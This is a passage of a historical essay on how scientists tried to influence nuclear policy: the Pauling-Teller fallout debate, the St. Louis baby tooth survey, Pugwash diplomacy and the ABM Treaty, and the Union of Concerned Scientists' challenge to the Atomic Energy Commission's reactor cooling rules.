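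Teller and a fellow weapons expert, Albert Latter, replied in *Life* magazine under a heading that called the fallout risk "overrated." According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate*, they argued that the chance of leukemia or bone cancer from fallout was negligible because an independent panel had found natural background radiation and medical X-rays more dangerous than the tests. Pauling and Teller debated on San Francisco television on February 20, 1958. Pauling read out passages from the *Life* article that he considered untrue. Teller said that small doses might be harmful, harmless, or even helpful.

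Teller's best argument was that the Soviet Union respected only force, that testing kept American forces strong, and that freedom was worth some risk. Someone could have accepted all of Pauling's numbers and still agreed with Teller, because this argument did not depend on fallout being harmless. Pauling wanted to discuss genetic damage, which science could estimate, but by the end the two men were arguing mostly about how to deal with the Soviet Union.

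At least one member of the public used politics to decide which scientists to believe. Time's *Fallout Fallout* printed a letter from a Philadelphia reader who wrote that a layman had to put his faith in either Teller or Pauling and Condon. He chose Teller because the other two had "so long leaned toward the left."

### The Senate inquiry

In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee subpoenaed Pauling. *Inquiry Subpoenas Pauling* (The Press, 1960) quotes him as saying the subject was "Communist participation in, or support of, a propaganda campaign against nuclear testing." He explained the petition at length and agreed to name the people he had written to. But he refused to name those who had helped him collect signatures, because he expected reprisals against them.

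Senator Thomas Dodd, who was running the inquiry, defended it in a newspaper that October. In Dodd (1960), *The Case of Dr. Pauling*, he accepted that most signers had acted in good faith and that Pauling had every right to petition. He wanted to know whether Communists had helped organize the petition. He asked for the original signatures, because Pauling had given the United Nations typewritten lists, and for the letters that had come with the signatures. He wrote that a petition was a public act and that nobody had a right to organize one in secret.

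The request for original signatures was reasonable. Of the 9,235 names presented in 1958, 3,769 came from socialist countries, where a government could easily encourage people to sign. The request for the letters was less reasonable, because they would have identified the helpers, and scientists had already lost security clearances over their political associations. The Harvard Crimson's *Men of Good Will* (1960) called the inquiry persecution.

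The subcommittee ordered Pauling to return with the names, but when he appeared again on October 11 it did not press the demand. The following March it made two accusations that had no bearing on whether strontium-90 causes cancer: that Pauling had shown "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and that Communists had exploited the petition (The Press, *Pro-Soviet Bias*, 1961).

Pauling suffered heavily for his politics, beginning before the petition. In the early 1950s he lost research grants, his security clearance and, for a time, his passport. As the fallout campaign went on, his critics put pressure on Caltech, and Hager says that he gave up the chairmanship of its chemistry division to reduce that pressure. Old friends avoided him. In 1960 Time's *Science* reported that many people viewed him as "a kind of kook," while describing his scientific credentials as pure gold. His critics attacked his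 judgment and loyalties rather than his scientific competence.

### The baby tooth survey

The St. Louis group, the Committee for Nuclear Information, began work in spring 1958, with Condon and Commoner among its leaders. It published bulletins and sent out speakers. Egan, in *Commoner, Barry (b. 1917)*, calls this approach the science information movement, which put scientific findings into ordinary language so that the public could take part in decisions.

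Its best-known project began that December. The biochemist Herman Kalckar had proposed in *Nature* that countries collect baby teeth to find out how much radioactive material children were absorbing. Researchers could not easily take bone from living children, but children shed their baby teeth naturally, and the strontium-90 in a tooth reflects how much was in the diet around the time the tooth formed.

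Louise Reiss, a physician, led women volunteers who distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Parents filled in background information and sent the form back with a tooth. Volunteers catalogued the teeth, and a laboratory at Washington University's dental school measured the strontium-90, which let researchers compare children born in different years. The children got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science." The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year, according to Washington University in St. Louis, and about 300,000 by 1970.

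The survey's most famous result is a fifty-fold rise in strontium-90 since 1950. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* gives that figure for children born in 1963, and Medical Xpress (2009) gives it for those born in 1964. The rise showed that strontium-90 from the tests was getting into children's bodies in growing amounts, but not how many of the children would fall ill. A fifty-fold increase may still leave a dose below the threshold for harm, if there is one, so Teller could have accepted the whole survey without changing his mind.

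### Was "information only" a form of advocacy?

The committee took a side by choosing to explain what fallout does to children rather than how nuclear deterrence works. Its leaders also had opinions. Time's *The Atom* quotes Condon's public warning that "many thousands of persons will die agonizing deaths." In 1997 Commoner described the committee's task as explaining how splitting atoms could turn milk into "a devastating global poison," and he called the test ban treaty a victory. Collecting children's teeth also put the subject before nearly every family in the city, whatever the laboratory found.

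The committee's defenders can fairly reply that every scientist chooses a subject for some reason, as even the strictest believers in value-free science accept. It matters more whether the committee's preferences affected its numbers or its account of what followed from them. The committee published measurements that anyone could use, and it did not claim that they required a test ban. Parents who read its bulletins could still decide that keeping up with the Soviet Union was worth the risk. The government had far more money and access, but it had been slow to give parents enough information to make that choice.

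On balance, the committee seems to have advocated public attention to fallout without advocating a policy. It was close to what Pielke calls a science arbiter, except that it chose its own questions instead of waiting to be asked.

Its restraint also had practical benefits. The mayor of St. Louis proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and the U.S. Public Health Service granted $197,454 for the laboratory. Neither would probably have supported a petition against government policy. In the year of the mayor's proclamation, a Senate subcommittee questioned Pauling. Investigators were not singling out scientists, since a House subcommittee also held hearings in 1962 on Women Strike for Peace, a campaign of ordinary citizens.

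### Which strategy did more for the 1963 treaty?

In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Admirers of each strategy have credited it with the treaty. When Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Norwegian Nobel Committee, gave Pauling the Peace Prize that December, he asked whether anyone believed the treaty would exist without a tireless, responsible scientist (Abrams, *Linus Pauling*, 2000). The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) says instead that the St. Louis study "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign.

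The popular claim that the baby tooth survey swayed Kennedy and the Senate is doubtful. Children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so those born in 1963 did not begin to lose theirs until about 1969, years after the treaty took effect. The fifty-fold figure for those children therefore cannot have influenced Kennedy or the Senate. The survey data available to them came from children born no later than about 1957, before the number of tests worldwide doubled in 1958. Reiss's son remembers Kennedy telephoning her in the spring of 1962, which suggests that the president was interested but not that she changed his mind.

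The better case for the committee is that it taught people to argue. Commoner recalled that the Senate received a flood of letters, many from parents, before it ratified the treaty. He thought the senators were moved less by the writers' fear than by their knowledge, because the writers could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. Commoner was not a neutral witness, and he noted that people credit the petition with persuading Kennedy to propose the treaty.

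The petition was better timed than the committee to influence Eisenhower. It reached the United Nations in January 1958, months before he offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31. When he made the offer, the committee was only a few months old and had not started to collect teeth. Hager judges that the petition significantly affected public opinion while it was still wavering, but he cites no polls. Eisenhower also had a study led by the physicist Hans Bethe, which found that the United States could detect Soviet tests, and this may have mattered more to him than the petition.

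Pauling probably did more than the committee to make the test ban a public issue, while the committee probably did more to make the public's objections hard to dismiss. Neither can claim most of the credit for the treaty, which three governments negotiated after public protest and private contacts between scientists. Both strategies depended on non-scientists to write letters and campaign. Mian (2015), in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow*, thinks this is still true of disarmament, and that "the scientist has to step aside" at some point.

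The treaty was closer to what worried parents wanted than to what Pauling had demanded. It ended the main source of fallout from the countries that signed, but they could still develop new weapons by testing underground. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, notes that France and China did not sign, and that France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

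## What did the private talks at Pugwash achieve?

The scientists at the Pugwash conferences tried to slow the arms race by talking to each other in private. The conferences are probably the best-known example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial discussions between citizens of rival states that are intended to inform their governments. Organizers of dialogues on AI have since used them as a model.

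The idea for the private talks came from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a statement that Bertrand Russell read out publicly in London on July 9, 1955. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the signers included nine Nobel Prize winners and one scientist from the Eastern bloc, Leopold Infeld of Poland. They said that the hydrogen bomb had put humanity in "universal peril," asked governments to end the arms race and nuclear testing, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference."

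Two years later, the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference. The official count is 22 participants, four of them from the Soviet Union. The organizers left out a 23rd, the physicist Eric Burhop, because they feared his left-wing views would make the meeting look partisan.

### The rules of the meetings

A small group called the Continuing Committee invited every participant, often on the personal recommendation of someone already involved. According to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*, participants met in private and as individuals, not as representatives of governments. This let Soviet and American scientists explore ideas without committing their governments to them, and concede points without the press reporting it.

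The organizers also wanted people who could quietly pass ideas to their governments and whom officials would listen to. They looked for Western scientists from both the left and the right, preferably with ties to the political establishment.

The rule that participants attended as individuals only partly held for the Soviets. The Soviet government controlled who could attend, kept watch on its delegates, and hoped in the early years to use the conferences for propaganda. This limited what the delegates could say, but it also gave Soviet leaders a reason to follow what they heard, which suited the Americans.

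Western critics called the participants communist stooges. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that some later studies treated scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. The organizers were careful about using the word "peace" because many people in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda. Given what Moscow wanted from the conferences, the suspicion was reasonable at first. But on missile defense, where Pugwash has its strongest claim to influence, the Americans seem to have done most of the persuading.

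### The break with Cyrus Eaton

Eaton made the suspicion worse. He had held conferences for educators, writers and politicians at his lodge in Pugwash since 1955, and he saw the scientists' meeting as one more in the series. He also liked publicity. In a 1958 television interview he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and in September 1959 he urged the organizers to immediately endorse Nikita Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the founder of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the leading American in Pugwash, answered that the conferences needed "self-restraint in public statements" to bring together scientists from both sides.

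In 1960 the Soviet Union gave Eaton its Lenin Peace Prize. That June the Continuing Committee decided to correct the impression that he had founded the movement, partly by writing a "true history of Pugwash." In September its American members told major newspapers that Eaton would attend future conferences only as a guest. The Soviet members, whose government admired Eaton, wanted him treated more gently and opposed dropping the name Pugwash, but the American group stopped using it.

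The break didn't end the attacks. In May 1961, the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Pauling published a report claiming that communists had exploited the conferences, and devoted twelve pages of it to Eaton. The break also left the scientists short of money. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarizes the historian Paul Rubinson's review of the research on Pugwash. The American group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, but in most years it had about half that. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. The Ford Foundation had turned Pugwash down in 1960, partly because of Eaton's politics, but began to give substantial support in the mid-1960s, so the separation may eventually have helped Pugwash raise money.

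### How to test a claim of influence

Private talks change policy only if scientists from the two sides meet, some of them change their minds, and those scientists then get their leaders to do something they would not otherwise have done. The last step is the hardest to prove. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant records remain classified and that informal talks are difficult to assess in any case. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced governments directly.

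Much of the favorable evidence comes from people who were involved. Participants in the negotiations for both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile treaty credited Pugwash, according to Rubinson's review. The review also reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his opposition to nuclear weapons. Karnofsky, whose foundation supported the project, found the case fairly strong but said he had not seen a detailed one.

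This testimony deserves some weight because negotiators know whom they listened to, but it is weaker evidence than a record from the time. Scientists who had spent years on these meetings naturally wanted to believe the meetings had mattered, and a statesman talking to Rotblat had little reason to tell him otherwise.

The "black box" proposal of 1962 reached the American and Soviet leaders but did not succeed. A ban on underground tests required a way to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes, and the United States wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors. At the Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for inspectors. In December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept a few such stations and two or three inspections a year.

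The United States demanded more inspections, at least eight a year, and the Soviet leadership was paranoid about them, according to *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025). American opponents of a ban also argued that the Soviets could hide tests in huge, deep caverns, which they claimed could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls this claim an exaggeration.

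Scientists had met, agreed on a proposal and got it to the top of the Soviet government, but the two governments still could not settle on a number of inspections. Better instruments could reduce the number of tremors that might be tests, but Moscow still had to decide how many foreign inspectors to tolerate, and Washington how much risk of cheating to accept. The 1963 treaty did not depend on the black boxes because it exempted underground tests. The proposal is therefore weak evidence for crediting Pugwash with the treaty, though it may have helped to keep the governments talking.

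### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. By the early 1960s, American scientists had come to believe that such a defense could make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, but at least some senior Soviet scientists thought it made a country safer.

One of their reasons was that the other side could overwhelm a defense by building more warheads, which was usually cheaper than building the defense. In von Hippel's example, the Soviet Union built 64 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States responded by developing multiple-warhead missiles that added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

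They also worried that defenses would give both governments a reason to strike first in a crisis. If each side had 1,000 warheads and a defense that could stop 200, the defense would be of little use against a full attack. But a side that struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's warheads could stop the remaining 200. Each government would know that the other had this reason to strike first.

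Before 1957 American and Soviet scientists had almost no opportunity to discuss such matters. The conferences gave them one, though Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, found that scientists needed smaller groups to have much effect. The most important of these groups was a joint study group on arms control, first suggested at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975, so members could return to the same arguments over many years.

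*Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that American scientists made the case against ABMs to their Soviet counterparts in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit them. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main study of the Soviet side, gathered evidence that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was skeptical in January of that year but became more sympathetic after several informal meetings. The evidence comes largely from two Americans who met him before and after, and accounts of his views differ. Still, it is fairly good evidence of persuasion by the standards of Soviet history.

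Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defense without going to Pugwash, after reading American arguments and thinking about the technology. The idea would therefore probably have spread anyway, though more slowly. American journals discussed missile defense mainly in terms of American interests, but at Pugwash, Soviet scientists could hear people they had come to trust explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union.

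Kubbig calls these discussions "trans-scientific." The participants used technical arguments, but they also debated whether missile defenses were desirable and how their countries should live with each other. Pugwash at least let later scientists ask what Moscow would accept, which the atomic scientists of 1946 could only guess.

There is much less evidence about what the Soviet scientists told their leaders, though they had good connections. In 1967 a leading scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed over ABM limits, and the political leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the joint study group that December, and one of the Soviet participants in Pugwash was a KGB agent who could have reported to the leadership directly. But hardly any records show a scientist urging a leader to limit ABMs. Soviet secrecy may well explain the lack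 of records, but it isn't evidence that scientists did so.

The treaty, signed in 1972, limited each country to two ABM sites, and the two governments cut this to one each in 1974. Neither could defend its whole territory. Kubbig credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a radical change in the Soviet position, and Evangelista also thinks the scientists had significant influence.

Other explanations are also plausible. Soviet leaders could have heard the same strategic argument from American officials before and during the negotiations, and they wanted some kind of arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. They may also have concluded that their missile defenses would never work well. This last possibility weakens Pugwash's claim the most, because the leaders would have lost almost nothing by giving up a useless weapon. If their technical advisers were all pessimistic, they would probably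 have signed whether or not they thought defenses were destabilizing, but the scientists' argument may have been decisive if some advisers were still hopeful. The surviving evidence does not clearly favor either view. Soviet officials did start to talk about ABMs in the Americans' terms, but they might have done so only to make negotiation easier.

American motives were also mixed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union in the same negotiation. The treaty therefore does not prove that the scientists' argument about stability had persuaded officials in Washington.

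As a rough illustration, someone might be 95 percent sure that Pugwash provided contact that would not otherwise have happened, 90 percent sure that this contact changed the minds of important people, 70 percent sure that those people then influenced the leaders' thinking, and 50 percent sure that the leaders would not have agreed without that influence. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps happened, multiplying them gives about a 30 percent chance that Pugwash made the difference to a major treaty. These figures are guesses, but a 30 percent chance would still be impressive for an organization whose American group often ran on about $25,000 a year.

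The treaty mattered partly because it was among the first agreements between the two governments to limit strategic arms. It didn't stop them from building offensive weapons, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success to raising an important subject at the right moment, building lasting networks and looking for common interests. That is sensible advice, but because he drew it from a success, we can't use it to judge how many other talks met the same conditions and accomplished nothing.

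### Contacts in the 1980s

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defenses in space. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov then organized a committee of scientists, which wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defense. Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel replied for the Federation of American Scientists, "We want the ABM Treaty strengthened rather than weakened." The two groups began a series of visits.

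The scientists' access to a leader is much clearer in this case. Velikhov traveled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became his close adviser. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August, but Reagan wasn't interested in joining him.

Von Hippel and colleagues describe how scientists then tried to show that the two countries could verify a halt. At a Moscow workshop in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on July 9 and began setting up three stations, which did much of what the black boxes had been meant to do.

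In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets also refrained. The Senate took six more years to agree. Negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but the United States has not ratified it.

The scientists also met to discuss what to do with old warheads. At a Washington workshop in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff spoke with Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, who soon became Russia's minister. Neff suggested that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal used 500 tons of uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear plants from 1993 to 2013.

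Von Hippel, Roald Sagdeev and Cochran were all participants, so their account needs the same caution as other claims of credit. Gorbachev stopped testing before the seismic stations were built, and he might have pursued disarmament without them. But the stations and the fuel deal are public knowledge, so the account is easier to check than a recollection of a private conversation.

### Private talks and public pressure

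In November 2025 von Hippel told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. His best example is the American missile defense system that President Johnson approved in 1967. The Army planned to put the interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, some with warheads as powerful as 300 Hiroshima bombs. Residents objected. Congress then began to listen to the system's scientific critics and eventually turned against it. Von Hippel says this forced Nixon to trade the system away for limits on the Soviet one. If he is right, the residents' opposition may have contributed as much to the ABM Treaty as anyone at Pugwash did.

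His argument seems to fit the United States better than the Soviet Union, whose leaders did not have to worry about suburban voters. Persuading Soviet leaders depended more on scientists with access to them, although Gorbachev came to see Western antinuclear movements as allies.

Public engagement can also lead to policies that scientists dislike. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and nine months later Reagan announced a missile defense plan that many scientists considered ineffective and counterproductive. But the uranium deal apparently needed no mass movement. Von Hippel chose examples that mostly ended in treaties, so they don't show how often politicians ignore scientists even when the public is engaged.

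Private channels are probably most useful when leaders already want an agreement, or when public pressure has made them want one. Scientists can then supply a workable proposal and some confidence that the other side might accept it, but they are badly placed to create the pressure themselves. A speaker in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* contrasts Pugwash, which tried to influence official negotiators, with Randall Forsberg, the founder of the freeze movement, who had an enormous effect on the American public. Pugwash could hardly have campaigned publicly as well, since its organizers had pushed Eaton aside because his public campaigning threatened the trust that the private talks required.

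## How did the Union of Concerned Scientists change the fight over reactor safety?

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had its greatest effect on nuclear power by questioning officials in public at hearings in 1972 and 1973, whereas Pugwash tried to win officials' trust by keeping its meetings private. None of the people who ran the UCS's case at the hearings had trained as a reactor engineer, and much of their authority came from getting the government's own experts to admit doubts.

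The Union of Concerned Scientists began as a protest about weapons. In December 1968, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed the physicist Kurt Gottfried a proclamation against American foreign policy and military research at universities. According to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, Gottfried rewrote it so that it "might be acceptable to the more senior faculty," and many science students and professors signed. On March 4, 1969, they stopped research for a day and held a teach-in. Their statement, which the group still quotes, called on scientists to unite to turn their hopes into "effective political action."

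UCS came to reactors through Daniel Ford, who was not a scientist. Primack and von Hippel tell his story in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. Ford had recently finished an economics degree at Harvard and was comparing ways of generating electricity. In the spring of 1971 he noticed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had given the public thirty days to request a hearing on the new Pilgrim nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He wrote to the Boston newspapers, but the *Globe* at first ran only a brief article that left out the deadline. A reporter then put him in touch with James MacKenzie, the physicist who chaired UCS.

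The group filed a petition hours before the deadline. The petition made it an intervenor, an outside party with the right to present evidence and question witnesses, and committed it to proceedings that could last for months.

Other citizens' groups were already fighting reactors over routine releases of radioactivity and the warm water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes. They also feared a catastrophic accident but had not found a respectable technical basis for that fear. Then a Chicago group told UCS about tests in Idaho that had gone badly.

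### Why a reactor can melt after it shuts down

A large reactor of the time held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal fuel rods. Water flowing between the rods carried away the heat and kept the metal at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit, while the centers of the rods reached about 4,000. The water also slowed the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction would stop if a pipe broke and the water escaped.

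The core would keep producing heat, however, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive and their decay can't be stopped. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 6 percent of full power. A plant that generates a billion watts of electricity produces about three billion watts of heat, so its core would still give off about 180 million watts, with no water to carry the heat away. An emergency core cooling system has to flood the core again within a minute or so. If it fails, the fuel starts to melt within minutes, and it could melt through the steel reactor vessel within an hour and the concrete floor below within about a day.

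Engineers had counted on the containment building, usually a concrete dome, to hold in the radioactivity if everything else failed. But larger reactors produced more decay heat, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed (Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010). From then on, the public's protection depended heavily on a cooling system that nobody had tested at full scale.

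The AEC could not break a large pipe in a working power plant as a test, so engineers predicted the result with computer programs called codes. The codes used simplified equations to estimate how fast water would escape, how hot the fuel would get and how quickly new water would reach it. The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build an experimental reactor in Idaho that could check these predictions, but the project kept falling behind schedule. From 1965 through 1968, the agency diverted or failed to spend $12 million, 8.5 percent of what Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. Its leaders were more interested in the breeder reactor, which would produce more fuel than it used.

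### The Idaho tests of 1970

While preparing for the larger experiment, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests in November and December 1970. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

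The tests weakened the case that reactors were safe, because the codes had not predicted the cooling failure in the model, and engineers relied on codes of this kind when they claimed that real systems would work. But the tests were poor evidence that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. The model also had only one coolant loop, while a commercial plant had two to four, so water that could not get in through a broken loop might still get in through another.

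Experiments at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee raised a second problem. Hot fuel rods swelled more than industry tests had suggested, which could block the channels between them. The metal could also become brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. Manufacturers had claimed it would withstand up to 2,700 degrees.

The AEC tried to keep all this quiet and at first did not tell even the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* put the Idaho tests on its front page on May 26, 1971. In June, before its own task force had finished studying the problem, the agency issued interim rules for emergency cooling. The rules limited the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,300 degrees and required plant owners to assume that some emergency water would be lost. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, since it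 faced congressional hearings, a backlog of license applications and a presidential energy program built around the breeder reactor.

UCS published its first report that July. It scaled up the AEC's 1957 estimate of the harm from a reactor accident to match the larger reactors of 1971. It concluded that under bad weather conditions, a release could kill people as far as 75 miles downwind, in a strip up to two miles wide. It also called the emergency cooling systems "likely to fail." The NBC and CBS evening news programs both covered the report.

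The report contained no new evidence about emergency cooling, as Walker points out, but the public and the news media could understand it. Its principal physicist, Henry Kendall of MIT, later admitted that at the time he had not been sure of the most basic differences between the two main types of reactor. The claim that the cooling systems were "likely to fail" also went beyond what the Idaho tests could support. UCS could have better defended the claim that nobody knew whether the systems would work.

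### The hearings on emergency cooling

In November 1971 Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge, where they were surprised to find that the laboratory's safety experts generally shared their misgivings. Kendall had used Oak Ridge data to calculate that about 85 percent of the fuel rods might swell enough to block most or all of a cooling channel. He asked whether he was using the data properly. The laboratory's associate director reported to AEC headquarters that he was, within the limits of the data's accuracy.

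That same month Ford questioned witnesses at a licensing hearing for the Indian Point 2 reactor, north of New York City. In December the licensing board told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim rules. The AEC called a single national hearing to avoid repeating the argument over every reactor.

The hearing opened in January 1972 before a board of AEC employees and took 135 days, spread over a year and a half. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the parties as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and the Consolidated National Intervenors. The Intervenors were a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, and UCS served as their technical arm.

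Lawyers for the industry objected to Ford, who admitted that he had never studied physics in college. A board member called him an "instant expert." But Kendall's teaching and research kept him from attending regularly, and the board provisionally let Ford ask questions because the intervenors said he was the best they could produce. Ford proved to be good at it. When he questioned Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, Shaw could not name any document he had consulted for his written testimony.

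The intervenors could not subpoena documents or witnesses, but their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC then released most of the staff memos he wanted. One, dated June 1, 1971, was by Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that evaluated cooling systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar. They objected to the whole approach of the interim rules, which the task force was still drafting, and wrote that the performance of the cooling systems could not "be defined with sufficient assurance to provide a clear basis for licensing." The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory job in January 1972, and he later left the agency.

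Cherry also asked the members of the AEC's task force whether any of them could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the codes were 20 percent lower, systems that passed the interim rules might not prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses had testified that an error of this size was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed with Lauben about the rules but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

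P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist whose work on fuel rods the AEC had cut off in 1971, testified that many of his colleagues shared his concerns. When Cherry asked him to back this up, he read out 28 names. One was William Cottrell, the director of Oak Ridge's nuclear safety program, who had already written to the AEC that he was "not certain" the rules would provide the assurance they promised.

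Kendall spent nearly two weeks under cross-examination in August 1972 and apparently did well. A lawyer for Westinghouse, the largest manufacturer, had promised to test him on 24 technical disciplines but never got beyond the second. The lawyer then asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more about emergency cooling than Kendall and Ford did. Ford answered that they would readily defer to the engineers who had spent their careers on it. Kendall said that Oak Ridge's experts knew enough, but that "they are not heard."

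UCS had a good answer to the complaint that outsiders had no business judging reactors, because it could point to people in the AEC's own laboratories who doubted the rules. It did not have to show that a Harvard economist understood heat transfer better than Westinghouse did. The people in the laboratories had little to gain by speaking. Besides Rosen, J. Curtis Haire lost his position as manager of the Idaho safety program after testifying that Shaw's office censored his laboratory's reports. His employer denied that this was a reprisal.

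The dissent has limits as evidence. Rittenhouse listed people he knew had reservations, so his list doesn't show how many of his other colleagues had none. Rosen believed that doubters were probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to the regulatory staff, but he was a doubter himself. Experts who doubted that the AEC had proved its case did not necessarily expect a meltdown, and some would probably have been satisfied with lower operating power and more experiments.

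### What the hearings changed

In their closing statements, all the manufacturers except General Electric wanted weaker rules. Kendall and Ford argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. By then the AEC had already told its local boards to ignore the cooling issue and proceed with seventeen new plants, and the intervenors felt betrayed.

The commissioners issued the final rules on December 28, 1973. The rules lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the metal from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees and filled some of the gaps that the hearings had exposed. The AEC's staff thought that some reactors might have to run at up to 20 percent less power until their owners improved the cooling systems, though others doubted that any would. Kendall dismissed the changes as largely "cosmetic." Walker and Wellock call them small but important.

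An independent review at Caltech took a position between the two sides. The AEC's own advisory committee had named fifteen parameters for which the agency had not shown that its assumptions erred on the side of safety. The Caltech review examined nearly all of them and singled out the rate at which water refills the core. It recommended a minimum standard for that rate, along with larger tests and possible design improvements. The review supported UCS's complaint that the AEC knew too little, but it treated this as a problem engineers could fix.

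The hearings seem to have changed the AEC more than its reactors. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research for conventional reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). UCS had made the conflict between those duties embarrassingly visible, but most of the credit isn't its own. The AEC had also lost a major court case over its environmental reviews and had angered people over radiation limits and the warm water discharged by nuclear plants.

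Walker criticizes both sides. He thinks the AEC turned a worrying technical question into a "public relations disaster" by withholding bad news and issuing rules too quickly. He also considers UCS's language alarmist. He believes that the debate obscured the defects of the Idaho model, the favorable results of other experiments and the low probability of a large pipe break, and that the open questions eventually proved resolvable with time, money and effort.

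Walker was the NRC's historian, though he writes that the agency did not interfere with his work. His criticism of UCS's language seems fair, but his point about time and money partly supports UCS's case, because the AEC had been unwilling to commit enough of either. Its chairman first appealed to the budget office for more money for this research after the Idaho tests had become a problem. The AEC also asserted that an accident was unlikely before it had a good way to calculate the probability. Half a century later, in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (2022), Ford charged that regulators had called the risk "vanishingly small" when they knew they lacked the evidence.

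### The dispute over WASH-1400

The AEC tried to supply the missing number with a study called WASH-1400. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the study to 1970, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see an unpublished 1965 report, which had found that an accident in one of the newer, larger reactors could be even worse than the AEC had estimated in 1957. The AEC refused to release the report but agreed to do a new study that would consider how likely an accident was as well as how much harm it could do.

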